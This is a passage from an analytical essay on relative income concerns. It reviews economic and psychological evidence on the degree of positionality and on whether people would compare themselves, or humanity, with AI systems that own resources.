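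These averages include many people who ignored the email or already knew about the site. If the email affected only the 28% who visited the site because of it, the effects on them were about 3.6 times as large, or roughly a third of a standard deviation in satisfaction. This probably overstates the effect on employees in general, because people who care about relative pay were more likely to look.

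The experiment also tested the tunnel effect. If workers treat colleagues' pay as a forecast of their own, those who learn that they earn less than others should be pleased, and those who learn that they earn more should worry that their pay has little room to rise. In an interview with Marketplace (2010), Card said that he and his co-authors had found "absolutely no evidence" of this. Their results don't rule out the tunnel effect elsewhere, since the lowest-paid staff in a university department with settled pay scales may have little reason to expect to earn what their colleagues do.

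Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who got the email were about 15% less likely to answer. This could bias the results if, say, contented people were the ones who didn't reply. To check, the researchers sent some staff a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. That email reduced replies by about as much, so the drop was probably a reaction to getting an extra email rather than to what people had learned about colleagues.

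It is less clear what the lower-paid staff minded. One of the three questions behind the satisfaction score was whether the respondent's pay was fair in relation to others in the department. Someone can resent an unfair salary without wanting to be ahead of anyone, and it is sensible to look for a new job after learning that similar work pays better. Card and colleagues therefore show that comparisons affect people, but a wish for standing may explain only part of the effect.

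In California only the low earners reacted, which suggests that γ is well above zero for people below the median and close to zero for people above it. The logarithmic model misses this difference because it assumes that moving ahead of others is as good as falling behind by the same proportion is bad. Solnick's later survey work fits the California result to some extent. The University of Vermont summed up the survey's picture of Americans as "Just ahead of the Joneses", which implies that they want only a small lead over their neighbours. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008), a study of professional athletes, found that players with below-average salaries performed worse as the gap grew. But the cause might run the other way if teams anticipate a player's decline and pay him less.

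Something like the California experiment happened across Norway in 2001, when tax records became easy to search online and anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare how happy richer and poorer Norwegians were before and after the change. He found that the change widened the gap in happiness between them by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

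These figures give a rough lower limit for γ. If the happiness gap was 100 before 2001 and 129 afterwards, at least 29/129, or 22%, of the later gap came from people being able to see one another's incomes. The same calculation for life satisfaction gives 17%. If all of this came from standing, γ was at least about 0.2 once incomes were public. Some of it may have had other causes, such as better treatment of people whom others now knew to be rich. Perez-Truglia found suggestive evidence that changes in how people saw their own relative income explained some, though probably not all, of the effect.

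If this reading of the Norwegian case is right, γ rose there because a website made comparison easier, so γ isn't a fixed fact about human nature.

### Does national growth make people happier?

The best-known argument for a high γ uses national data on happiness. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country are happier, but that economic growth does not raise average happiness. Clark, Frijters and Shields later took up this puzzle. Easterlin also found that people in rich and poor countries were about equally happy. He and others concluded that only relative income seems to matter.

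Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) disputed this and argued that economic growth does raise reported happiness. Card and colleagues cite this work as evidence that absolute income matters more than relative income.

The logarithmic model shows what each result would imply. Let a person's reported happiness be

*H* = β(ln *c* − γ ln *ĉ*),

where *ĉ* is now average consumption in her country and β converts utility into points on the survey's scale. When researchers compare people in one country in one year, *ĉ* is the same for everyone, so happiness rises with ln *c* at the rate β. When the whole country grows, *c* and *ĉ* rise together and the rate is only β(1 − γ). Dividing the second rate by the first gives 1 − γ.

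If growth adds nothing to happiness, as Easterlin found, γ is 1. If absolute income matters more than relative income, as Stevenson and Wolfers believe, γ is below 0.5.

The calculation depends on reported happiness meaning the same thing in rich and poor societies. Alpizar and colleagues cite the economists Brekke and Osmani, who argue that it may not. People may judge their happiness against a norm that rises with income, so someone who answers "very happy" in a rich society could be happier than someone who gives the same answer in a poor one. Average scores could then stay flat while people's lives improved, and Easterlin's γ of 1 would be too high.

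It would also be too high if the comparison within a country exaggerates how much money affects happiness. Health and cheerfulness may help people earn more. Some of the difference in happiness between rich and poor would then not be caused by income, so economic growth could not be expected to reproduce it. Habituation, described in the previous section, can also flatten the trend in happiness even if people don't compare themselves with others.

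Comparisons between countries can mislead in the opposite direction, making γ look too small. People in rich countries may be happier partly because they know they are richer than foreigners, and these comparisons would count that benefit of standing as a benefit of absolute wealth. Changes over time within one country are a better test, but growth comes with changes in health, working hours and family life that also affect happiness. The national data are therefore a weak guide to the size of γ.

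### A plausible range

| Evidence | What it suggests about γ | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Alpizar and colleagues, imaginary societies | Mean 0.45, middle student about 0.3 | Students, imaginary choices, small sacrifices |
| Luttmer, neighbours' earnings | Above 0 | Local prices and public goods |
| Kuhn and co-authors, lottery prizes | Close to 0 | One-off windfalls may not confer status |
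| Card and colleagues, colleagues' pay | Above 0 for people who are behind | Unfairness may explain part of it |
| Perez-Truglia, public tax records | At least about 0.2 | Not all of the effect is about standing |
| Easterlin, national growth | 1 | Shifting norms, habituation |
| Stevenson and Wolfers, national growth | Below 0.5 | People may compare themselves with other countries |

The evidence suggests that people care about both what they have and how it compares with what others have. An email about colleagues' pay made the lowest-paid staff at a university less satisfied, which should not have happened if they cared only about their own pay. But 44% of the Costa Rican students would give up no more than a small amount of income to put their grandchild ahead, so they did not care only about relative standing.

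The average γ for income is probably between about 0.2 and 0.5. The lower end comes from Norway, and the upper end is just above the Costa Rican mean. It is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because questionnaires draw attention to other people's incomes and ask for only small sacrifices. For housing and cars, the average may be as high as 0.6. These figures are judgements based on studies that measured different things, and a study of a different population could change them.

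The range includes one third, the threshold for choosing between world 1 and world 2 in the simplest case. It doesn't reach two thirds, the threshold when the total in world 2 is a billion units. Someone with an average γ who treated AI systems' wealth the same way as other people's might therefore choose either world in the simplest case, but would choose world 2 if its total were a billion units.

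People differ widely around this average, however. If the Costa Rican students counted AI systems in this way, about 49% would prefer world 1 in the first case and about 37% in the second. Making humans in world 2 a thousand times richer would change the minds of only about one student in eight, because so many had a degree close to 0 or above 1. In practice more would probably change their minds, since few people who give up a third of an income in a questionnaire would really give up 99.99% of what they could have.

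All of this evidence comes from comparisons among humans at present levels of wealth. Keynes expected relative needs to become more important once people had satisfied their absolute ones, in which case γ might be higher in a much richer world. There is little sign of this in Costa Rica, where students with richer parents cared less about relative income, though they may have been comparing themselves with a group richer than the national average. Studies in poor countries have given mixed results. The Costa Rican students also chose between societies whose average incomes differed by a factor of only 1.5, whereas total resources in world 2 are 1,000 times those in world 1.

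## Does humanity's total share affect anyone's standing among other humans?

The studies in the previous section measured how people respond to other people's houses, salaries and tax records. If those are the only comparisons that matter to someone, AI systems could own nearly everything without lowering her standing, as long as every human's share shrank by the same proportion.

### Why proportional losses cancel out

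If person *i* holds an amount *h*ᵢ, humanity's amount *A* is the sum of all the *h*ᵢ. Its share is *A*/*R*, where the total *R* includes whatever AI systems hold. A person's standing among humans depends only on the *h*ᵢ. So if AI systems get richer while every human keeps the same holdings, humanity's share falls but nobody's standing among humans changes, whether one measures it by ratio, difference or rank.

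Now suppose human holdings do change, and some event multiplies all of them by the same positive number *k*. Let *ĥ*ᵢ be the average holding in person *i*'s reference group, which may be her siblings or the whole species but includes only people. Her ratio to that average is now

*kh*ᵢ / *kĥ*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ / *ĥ*ᵢ,

which is what it was before. Her rank is also the same, because *kh*ᵢ is greater than *kh*ⱼ exactly when *h*ᵢ is greater than *h*ⱼ, so nobody overtakes anybody. Her difference from the average does change, since

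*kh*ᵢ − *kĥ*ᵢ = *k*(*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ).

For example, suppose humanity consists of two people, Maria with 2 units of resources and Tom with 1. A disaster then reduces their holdings to a hundredth, leaving her with 0.02 and him with 0.01. She still ranks first and has twice as much as he does. But her lead has shrunk from 1 unit to 0.01, so if Tom cares about the size of the gap, the disaster has improved his standing.

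On the difference measure, people who are behind therefore have a reason to welcome a shared loss, and people who are ahead have a reason to resist one. If everyone compares themselves with the average of all the others, the differences add up to zero both before and after the loss. But if people dislike being behind and get nothing from being ahead, as Card and colleagues' experiment in California suggests, their standing improves overall as humanity gets poorer, which is no reason for humanity to hold on to a large share.

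The logarithmic model shows what people do lose. When everyone's consumption falls to a hundredth, each person's utility falls by

(1 − γ) ln 100 ≈ 4.61(1 − γ).

The higher a person's γ, the less she minds a loss that everyone shares. With γ = 1, she would not regret giving up 99% of what she owned if everyone else did the same. Caring about relative standing in this way weakens the case for humanity keeping resources.

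Comparing people only with other humans also changes the choice between world 1 and world 2. If the distribution among humans is the same in both worlds, moving to world 2 multiplies everyone's consumption by ten and raises utility by (1 − γ) ln 10, so anyone whose γ is below 1 prefers world 2. When the comparison included AI systems, γ had to be below one third.

Standing among humans can be a reason to favor a particular distribution of whatever humanity has. People may disagree about which distribution to choose, since Maria and Tom would each rank higher by having more than the other. But if people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, they have some reason to agree on a fairly equal division.

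### Uneven losses

The proof requires *k* to be the same for everyone, but a real loss would probably affect some people more than others. The table shows several ways Maria and Tom's holdings could change.

| | Maria | Tom | AI systems | Humanity's share | Tom's holdings ÷ Maria's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Both lose 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 1% | 0.50 |
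| Only Maria loses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Tom loses most | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Maria owns powerful AI systems | 29 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |

Humanity's share falls to 67% whether Maria bears the whole loss or Tom bears most of it, but Tom catches up with her in the first case and falls far behind in the second. He can't work out which has happened from humanity's share alone.

In the last row, Maria's AI systems have made her very rich. She owns everything they produce, so humanity still holds 100% of resources. Tom still has his one unit, but that is now only about 3% of what Maria has. If he cared only about his ratio to Maria, he would prefer the row where both lose 99%, even though it leaves him with a hundredth of a unit. A policy could therefore fully preserve humanity's share while most people's standing among other humans fell sharply.

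An AI system with its own resources might also reward the people who help it. Humanity's share would then fall while a few humans rose above the rest. People who care about their standing among humans would have a reason to resist the AI system's gains, but their complaint would be about its allies, and they would have the same complaint if the allies had made their money some other way.

Owning powerful AI could put someone ahead in cognitive ability as well as wealth. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work people can do. It argues that human labour would soon become worthless, and that whoever could spend most on computing power for AI would have access to greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. Intelligence was among the goods for which Solnick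 and Hemenway's students cared most about relative position. If money could buy something like intelligence, unequal wealth would matter more to people's sense of standing than it does now.

### Inequality after human-level AI

AI systems could change people's relative standing by replacing labour, even if the systems never own anything. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that capital's share of total income may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, which would tend to make incomes much more unequal. Suppose Maria earns 100 in wages and 100 in dividends, while Tom earns 100 in wages. AI then replaces both their jobs, her dividends after tax rise to 1,000, and the state pays each of them 200. Tom's income has doubled, but it has fallen from half of Maria's to a sixth, even though humans still own everything.

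Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay by Rudolf Laine, who expects existing inequalities to become permanent. As Alexander summarises the argument, AI takes over all work, including starting companies, so people can no longer rise through talent or effort. Everyone gets about equally good AI investment advice and earns the same rate of return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed however fast the economy grows.

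This is the proportional case again, with *k* above 1. Everyone keeps the same ratio and rank, although the gaps between them grow. Laine worries that the ranking would last forever. His best case resembles a much richer but static Norway, where everyone lives well and people matter mainly because of what they or their relatives did before AGI. Someone who hoped to climb would lose that hope even though her present standing had not changed. A larger share for humanity would not restore that hope, because the distribution would still be fixed.

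The ranking might also change a great deal before it settled. Shares in AI companies could rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else, giving their owners a much larger *k* than other people. Laine also thinks governments would have less reason to redistribute. Today a strong economy needs an educated and fairly free workforce, which can demand democracy and a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove much of that pressure.

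Equal returns alone would not freeze the distribution, however, because people also differ in how much they spend. If two people start with the same wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 1% of her wealth each year and the other spends 3%, the one who spends less will be about *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as rich after a century. In a more extreme example from Alexander, investments grow a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, 500 times the annual income of a friend who saved nothing. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years, the widest gap might be between people who had been investing since before AGI and people born long afterwards.

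Other forces would push towards equality. If a fortune is split equally among four children, and each child's share among four more, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. Alexander thinks governments are fairly likely to intervene, because voters who accept inequality while growth still depends on capitalism might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats.

A simple tax shows how far redistribution could change standing. Suppose the state takes a fraction *t* of all income and pays it back in equal amounts. Someone whose income was *r* times the average then has

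(1 − *t*)*r* + *t*

times the average. With *t* = 0.2, a person with no income of her own receives 20% of the average, and someone who had ten times the average now has 8.2 times. The gaps shrink by a fifth, but everyone's rank stays the same unless the tax takes everything. People who care about rank would therefore gain nothing in standing from a policy that people who care about ratios might value highly.

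Trammell and Ho compare redistribution schemes by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives citizens cash, but they can influence the companies that earn it only through the government they elect, which can tax and regulate those companies. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns capital and distributes the dividends, adds the state's rights as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets of their own, perhaps with voting rights and limits on selling. Trammell and Ho focus on economic security, since payments might stop once recipients' labour was worth little, though they note that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people. Control might also affect standing, since two people with equal incomes may not feel equal if one lives on her own shares and the other on a payment that someone else can end.

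All of these forecasts assume that people's property rights survive. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that a well-aligned AI would preserve whatever arbitrary distribution of wealth existed when it took over, and says that people who had sped up AI in the hope of a reward could end up with nothing. *Dos Capital* argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, the best returns will go to the systems instructed to seek them, and AI systems will eventually control all of it. Anyone who expects this has a strong reason to worry about humanity's share, because people would have little or nothing to live on. But people's standing among other humans would still depend on how they divided any property they had left.

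### When resources buy years of life

Inequality among humans can also matter for reasons other than standing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future the group recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. In the epilogue, wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of resources in space. People can trade their claims, so some buy other people's galaxies. Even the poorest are rich by 2026 standards.

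A July 2026 reply to the scenario objected that this inequality would affect how long people live. A mind needs usable energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much as one. Extra rooms in a mansion soon add little, but a person's possible lifespan might keep rising almost in proportion to what they owned. The reply concluded that the owner of one galaxy would have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.

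The owner of one galaxy wants more years of life, and she would want them just as much if nobody else had more. The rich person's thousand galaxies matter to her because she could have used some of them herself. The size of the gap can make this look like a complaint about relative position. But destroying the thousand galaxies would not let her live a day longer, whereas it would help her if she wanted a purely positional good.

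Someone who is indifferent to status can still want humanity to have a large share of resources because they want a long life. If humanity's holdings fell to a hundredth of their current size and everyone lost in proportion, each person would keep their place in the ranking but could live only about a hundredth as long. If the total is fixed, as Christiano thinks it nearly is, people can get the resources for longer lives only if humanity has a larger share.

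It gives weaker support to an equal division than the reply suggests. If years of life rise exactly in proportion to resources, moving a galaxy from a rich person to a poor one adds as many years to the poor person's life as it takes from the rich person's. To favour the transfer, one has to think that years matter more to people who have fewer, or that the unequal division is unfair. Both views are plausible, but the physics doesn't establish either of them.

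The reply proposed two remedies. One was to forbid people from selling their claims to space, because when Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, many sold them cheaply and a few buyers gained control. The other was to leave most resources unallocated at first and distribute them in later rounds. Both would change how humans divided space among themselves without changing humanity's total share.

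### Many status hierarchies

So far, standing has meant a person's place in a single distribution of wealth. Jeff Kaufman's *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018) argues that status needs only local agreement. The hundred people in a village can't all think of themselves as the most important villager, but they can agree that every villager ranks above outsiders. The next village can believe the same about itself, so everyone is near the top of the hierarchy they notice most. Birdwatchers and folk dancers can similarly rank the worst member of their group above everyone outside it.

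Splitting people into groups with separate rankings doesn't raise the average person's standing. If a hundred people are divided into ten clubs of ten, there are ten first places instead of one, but also ten last places. In a forum discussion about whether status has to be zero-sum, one person gave the example of being the best left-handed pitcher in minor-league baseball, and another objected that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero.

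The objection is right about ranks, but satisfaction also depends on which contests people care about. Suppose Maria, Tom and Ines place as follows.

| | Chess | Singing | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Tom | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Ines | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

If Maria, Tom and Ines care equally about chess, singing and running, each has an average rank of second. If Maria cares only about chess, Tom only about singing and Ines only about running, each ranks first in the activity they care about. Their ranks in the three activities are the same in both cases, but in the second everyone is as satisfied with their standing as they can be. Kaufman similarly points out that most drivers can be above average by their own standards if some value speed and others safety or courtesy.

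Wei Dai has suggested a stranger reason why a contest for status might not be zero-sum. Some theories in physics and philosophy imply that observers differ in "measure", roughly how much each one's experience counts. If the winner of a contest gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but the winner has twice the measure, the weighted total is 2 × 10 − 10 = +10. One commenter found it odd that two people in the same conversation should differ in measure, and another said that differences in how people define status would have the same effect. This second, more ordinary explanation is enough to account for the example of Maria and her friends.

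People can't always choose which contests matter to them, though. Kaufman admits that someone who socializes only with birdwatchers will still think of a senator or film star as having high status. He treats status within a group as an addition to general status, and he finds that status from several groups doesn't simply add up. Someone who dances, works at Google and belongs to a charitable movement gets the full benefit of all three only among people who belong to all three.

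Time is another limit. *The Melancholy of Subculture Society* describes a critic's worry that sleep and work take up two thirds of the day, so anyone who divides the rest among several subcultures will not get far in any of them. If AI did all the work, people would have more time to become good at something. They might also need new hierarchies more, since they could no longer gain standing through a career.

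Distance may make a general ranking easier to ignore. *Everyone can be high status in utopia* argues that even an emperor of the universe would not lower people's self-esteem if neither they nor anyone they knew had heard of him. It predicts that such isolation will become more common if minds run much faster than they do now. To a mind running a billion times faster than ours, light would seem to travel only about a kilometre an hour, so messages between distant places would seem to take extremely long, and separate cultures would form with their own rankings.

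Alexander imagines something similar without faster minds. The rich might settle on worlds of their own, and by the year 10,000 the average person might never have met anyone with a different level of wealth. Humanity's total share would then matter slightly to standing among humans, because people need room to live apart, but they would not need a large share for that. Alexander counts about 3,000 billionaires today and 400 billion stars in the galaxy. If humans kept only 1% of those stars, each billionaire could still have more than a million.

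## Would people compare themselves, or humanity, with AIs?

The argument for preserving humanity's share depends on people comparing themselves with AI systems, because if all humans lost the same proportion of their resources, their ratios and ranks among other humans would stay the same. Nobody can yet observe how people would react to AI systems that owned much of the world. But psychologists have studied how people choose whom to compare themselves with, and researchers have also studied people alongside machines at work and in games for money.

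A person might compare herself with an AI system and mind that it is richer than she is. She might also compare humanity with AI systems and mind that they own more than humans do, even if she is comfortable herself. Experiments so far show little sign of personal envy of machines. Research on rivalry between groups gives somewhat more reason to think that people could mind on humanity's behalf.

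### How people choose a reference group

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that they prefer to use an objective test where one exists. Someone who wonders whether she can lift 50 kilos can try it, but no such test will tell her whether she is a good pianist, so she has to compare her playing with that of other pianists.

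Festinger thought that people prefer to compare themselves with someone similar in the ability or opinion in question. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) explains that, in his view, comparison with a similar person gives a more precise and stable evaluation than comparison with a very different one. An amateur pianist learns little about her playing from the fact that a concert soloist is better. If Festinger was right, people judging their own ability at a task will mostly ignore an AI system that far surpasses everyone at it.

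However, the theory leaves open what counts as similar. The encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes* reports that one later psychologist called the 1954 paper a "masterpiece of ambiguity", and lists the meaning of similarity among the unclear points. In 1977 Goethals and Darley suggested that people sometimes compare themselves with others who are similar in attributes related to an ability, rather than in the ability itself. A sixty-year-old runner may compare her times with those of other sixty-year-olds, even if her times are closer to those of some twenty-year-olds. Similarly, a translator might dismiss an AI system's speed because the system never sleeps and can run as a thousand copies.

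Festinger was also explaining how people find out how good they are, and people have other reasons to compare themselves with others. A tenant may learn nothing about herself from her landlord's wealth and still resent it. The British sociologist W. G. Runciman studied such resentment in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), which asks how social order persists despite widespread inequality. Part of his answer was that people had narrow reference groups. Manual workers mostly compared themselves with people in similar circumstances, so the wealth of the very rich troubled them less than one might expect.

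Runciman said that a person is relatively deprived of something if she doesn't have it, wants it, sees that others have it, and thinks it feasible that she should have it. The last condition matters a great deal when the others are AI systems. Suppose an AI system owns a thousand square kilometres of solar panels in a desert. Someone may feel deprived of the land if she believes her government could have kept it for its citizens, but feel nothing if she believes humans could never have built the panels. Resentment could therefore fade as people got used to AI ownership, or grow if politicians persuaded them that the property was rightfully theirs.

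Neither theory rules out comparison with machines, but both suggest that AI systems becoming rich wouldn't be enough to prompt it, since people already ignore many humans who are far richer than they are.

### Losing a job to a robot

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) compared how people feel about workers losing their jobs to robots and to other people. Participants imagined that a firm was replacing staff. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% preferred the firm to replace its workers with other people when they judged the situation as outside observers, but only 40% did when their own jobs were at risk. As observers, they felt more anger, frustration and sadness if robots replaced the workers, but when their own jobs were at risk, they felt more of these emotions if other people replaced them.

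The researchers explain the reversal by self-threat, their term for harm to a person's sense of her own worth. Being replaced by a more capable human invites a more painful comparison than being replaced by a robot. This is roughly what Festinger's theory predicts, since the human is the more similar rival.

However, participants saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future. Someone who loses her job to a colleague can look for the same kind of work elsewhere, but a robot that can do her job may soon be doing it everywhere. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs said that for people who lose a job to a robot, boosting self-esteem is less of a priority than teaching new skills. In the terms used earlier, losing a job to a robot damages relative standing less, and absolute prospects more, than losing it to a person.

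These job losses were imagined, and 40% of participants still preferred to be replaced by a human. The robots also owned nothing. If a robot kept its wages and used them to outbid the worker it had replaced for a house, she might compare herself with it in a way that she wouldn't with an ordinary factory machine.

### Games in which a machine earns money

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, came closer to this case by giving machines earnings. They recruited 1,198 Americans online, 899 of whom made decisions that affected real payments. Each decision-maker faced 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them more favourable to the decision-maker. In some versions the partner had first decided whether to let the participant choose. The researchers then varied who the partner was and what happened to its money.

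A statistical model sorted the decision-makers into three types. People of the "spiteful" type strongly preferred to be ahead of their partner and to avoid falling behind.

| Partner | Who received its earnings | Unselfish choices | Spiteful type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% | 10.7% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3% | 15.3% |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% | 20.7% |
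| Machine | The machine "kept" them | 13.4% | 41.3% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | 55.3% |

The spiteful choices in the last column may not reflect a desire to beat machines. They were most common when nobody received the machine's earnings, so there was no rival who could end up richer or poorer than the participant. Participants may have seen no reason to protect a payment that no one would get. The case where the machine "kept" its earnings was much the same, because the researchers never paid the money out and the machine couldn't spend it.

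The model's estimates of envy are more informative. Write π₁ for the participant's payment and π₂ for the partner's. Leaving aside any reaction to what the partner did earlier, the utility of a participant who is behind is

*u* = (1 − α)π₁ + απ₂.

If α is 0, she cares only about her own payment. If α is negative, she would give up some of her own money to reduce her partner's. The estimate was −0.07 with a human partner and between −0.12 and 0.04 in the versions with machines.

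These numbers can be converted into degrees of positionality. If α = −*a*, the utility is π₁ + *a*(π₁ − π₂), so an extra pound brings a benefit of 1 directly and *a* through improved standing. The degree of positionality is therefore *a*/(1 + *a*), which is about 0.07 for comparisons with a human and at most 0.12/1.12 ≈ 0.11 for comparisons with a machine.

Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind whether their partner is a human or a machine. The estimates are similar for both, but so close to zero that they could equally mean people hardly minded being behind either. Participants played against strangers for a few pounds, and the game probably understates how much people care about standing in ordinary life. The surveys and the Norwegian tax records suggested a degree of 0.2 to 0.5 for comparisons between people.

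The difference between human and machine partners was much clearer when the participant was ahead. She would give up about 53 pence to raise another human's payment by £1, but almost nothing to raise the payment of a machine with no human beneficiary. So people lose most of their concern for the other side when no human benefits, but they don't clearly become more envious.

People may be more bothered by a machine's wealth if they think the machine wants it. Von Schenk and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 299 people rated their agreement that machines need or desire money at 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement rose to 65 for the weaker claim that machines behave as if they desire money when programmed to. An AI system that bargained, invested and defended its property in court might therefore seem more like a rival owner than the machines in this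 game did.

Whether people compared themselves with an AI system would also depend on who they thought was behind it. Some participants received no information about the machine's earnings, and afterwards 42% of them said that the money went to nobody. Only 18% of a separate group, who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, believed this. The participants with money at stake seem to have adopted a belief that excused keeping more for themselves. People who resented an AI system's wealth might similarly come to believe that some billionaire secretly controlled it, and they would then be comparing themselves with another human.

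### Racing a robot

In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (2019), Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo looked for signs of envy in how hard people worked. Groups of three took turns colouring in patterns on a grid, with 12 seconds per turn. In some groups, a robot replaced one person. The researchers set it to make as many mistakes and leave as many squares empty as the average human worker. Either the group split its earnings equally, or each worker earned one cent for every correct square and lost one cent for every wrong one.

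When each worker is paid only for her own output, one person's effort doesn't change anyone else's pay. An envious worker still has a reason to work harder, since that keeps her from falling behind. If she envies robots as much as people, putting a robot in the group should make no difference to her.

After the task, the researchers gave everyone a questionnaire about dividing money and used the answers to identify envious workers, who avoided earning less than others. In groups with a robot, envious workers earned about 19 cents less per five-minute period, out of a possible 370 or so, than envious workers in all-human groups. Among workers who weren't envious, the difference was close to zero. The difference was largest, at 28 cents, among people whose answers showed that they liked to be ahead.

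Corgnet and colleagues conclude that envious people race against humans but not against robots. The effect is notable because each group with a robot still included another human to race against. But the samples were small, with 41 envious workers and 17 who liked to be ahead, divided between groups with and without a robot. The robot was also no better than an average person, so workers would often have been ahead of it and had little reason to envy it.

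Von Schenk and colleagues refer to a "general envy toward machines", while Corgnet and colleagues found that envious workers didn't compete with robots. The data conflict less than these descriptions suggest. Average envy in the payment game was close to zero for every kind of partner, so a minority could still have envied humans and ignored machines. Neither result supports giving an AI system's wealth the same weight as a neighbour's when someone chooses between world 1 and world 2.

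Attitudes to machines may also change as people deal with them more. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied people who thought their partners were machines. As the title indicates, people overcame some of their bias against them when rewards and punishments were possible. The study concerns cooperation, but the same experience could lead people to see machines more as members of society, and so to envy them more readily.

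### When machines pull ahead

People can protect their standing by changing what they compete over. In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin tested whether people also do this on behalf of humanity. They began with 20 human attributes. People thought AI systems shared some of these, such as using logic or language, while others seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs.

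According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers then split about 800 people into two groups. Half read an article about the AI revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as morality and relationships.

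This shows that people do compare humans with AI systems, at least when an article prompts them to. It also suggests how they might cope if AI systems owned most of the world's wealth. They could decide that wealth had never been what made humans important, and might then feel no loss of standing as humanity's share fell. But people give up nothing by changing a rating on a questionnaire, and someone who can't afford land near her family may find it harder to decide that wealth is unimportant.

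In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI and stop changing their idea of what it means to be human, or will keep finding new traits that set humans apart as machines acquire more of the old ones.

Chess gives some idea of whom people compare themselves with after machines surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Standing among humans still matters in chess because players went on comparing themselves with one another. They still compete for the world championship and care about their ratings. A grandmaster who falls from fifth to tenth in the world has lost something she values, even though she was far weaker than the best programs at either rank.

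Some people do compare themselves with AIs. The Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, giving as one reason that even the top human player could no longer be the best. He had been near the top of the human ranking, so a superior machine changed his position more than it changed an amateur's. If people react to AI wealth in the same way, the richest humans may mind it most, since most people are already used to others being far richer.

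Chess is also an unusually favourable case because tournament rules keep programs out, so grandmasters don't lose titles or prize money to them. An AI system that owned resources would bid against people for land and energy. Someone could ignore its superior intelligence and still have to compete with its wealth whenever she tried to buy something.

### Comparison on behalf of a group

Runciman also distinguished two kinds of relative deprivation. EBSCO's *Social Movement Theory* describes them as egoistic deprivation, in which a person feels deprived compared with other people, and fraternal deprivation, in which a group is discontented with its status compared with another group's. A well-paid member of an ethnic minority may be content with her own salary but angry that her group owns so little.

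Fraternal deprivation could restore the link between humanity's share and relative values, because humanity can fall behind even when nobody's place among humans changes.

One can add this concern to the logarithmic model. As before, let γ be the weight a person gives to her consumption relative to other people's. Let δ be the weight she gives to humanity's share of all resources, *s*, with the remaining weight on her own consumption:

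*u* = (1 − γ − δ) ln *c* + γ ln(*c*/*ĉ*) + δ ln *s*.

Here *ĉ* is average consumption among other people only. Going from world 1 to world 2 multiplies everyone's consumption by 10 and divides humanity's share by 100, so her utility changes by

(1 − γ − 3δ) ln 10.

She prefers world 1 if δ is greater than (1 − γ)/3. If she doesn't compare herself with other people at all, δ has to be above one third. If γ is 0.35, in the middle of the plausible range, δ only has to be above about 0.22, because growth that everyone shares is worth less to her. When world 2 contains a billion units, the threshold for the same person rises to about 0.43.

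Is δ above zero for most people, and could it be that large? According to *The social dimension in relative deprivation*, the central idea of relative deprivation theory is that people's sense of deprivation explains militant collective behaviour better than their absolute level of deprivation does. That makes a positive δ plausible for some groups, but protesters usually want better wages, housing or rights as well as a better position relative to others. To isolate the wish for a lead, researchers need a choice in which the group must give something up to get a larger lead.

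The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues designed such a choice in 1971. They divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asked each boy to allocate money to other boys identified only by number and group. He chose one column from a table of payments and could not give himself anything. The table below is like one he might have seen, with rows added for the lead and the total.

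| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of his own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Member of the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| His group's lead | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

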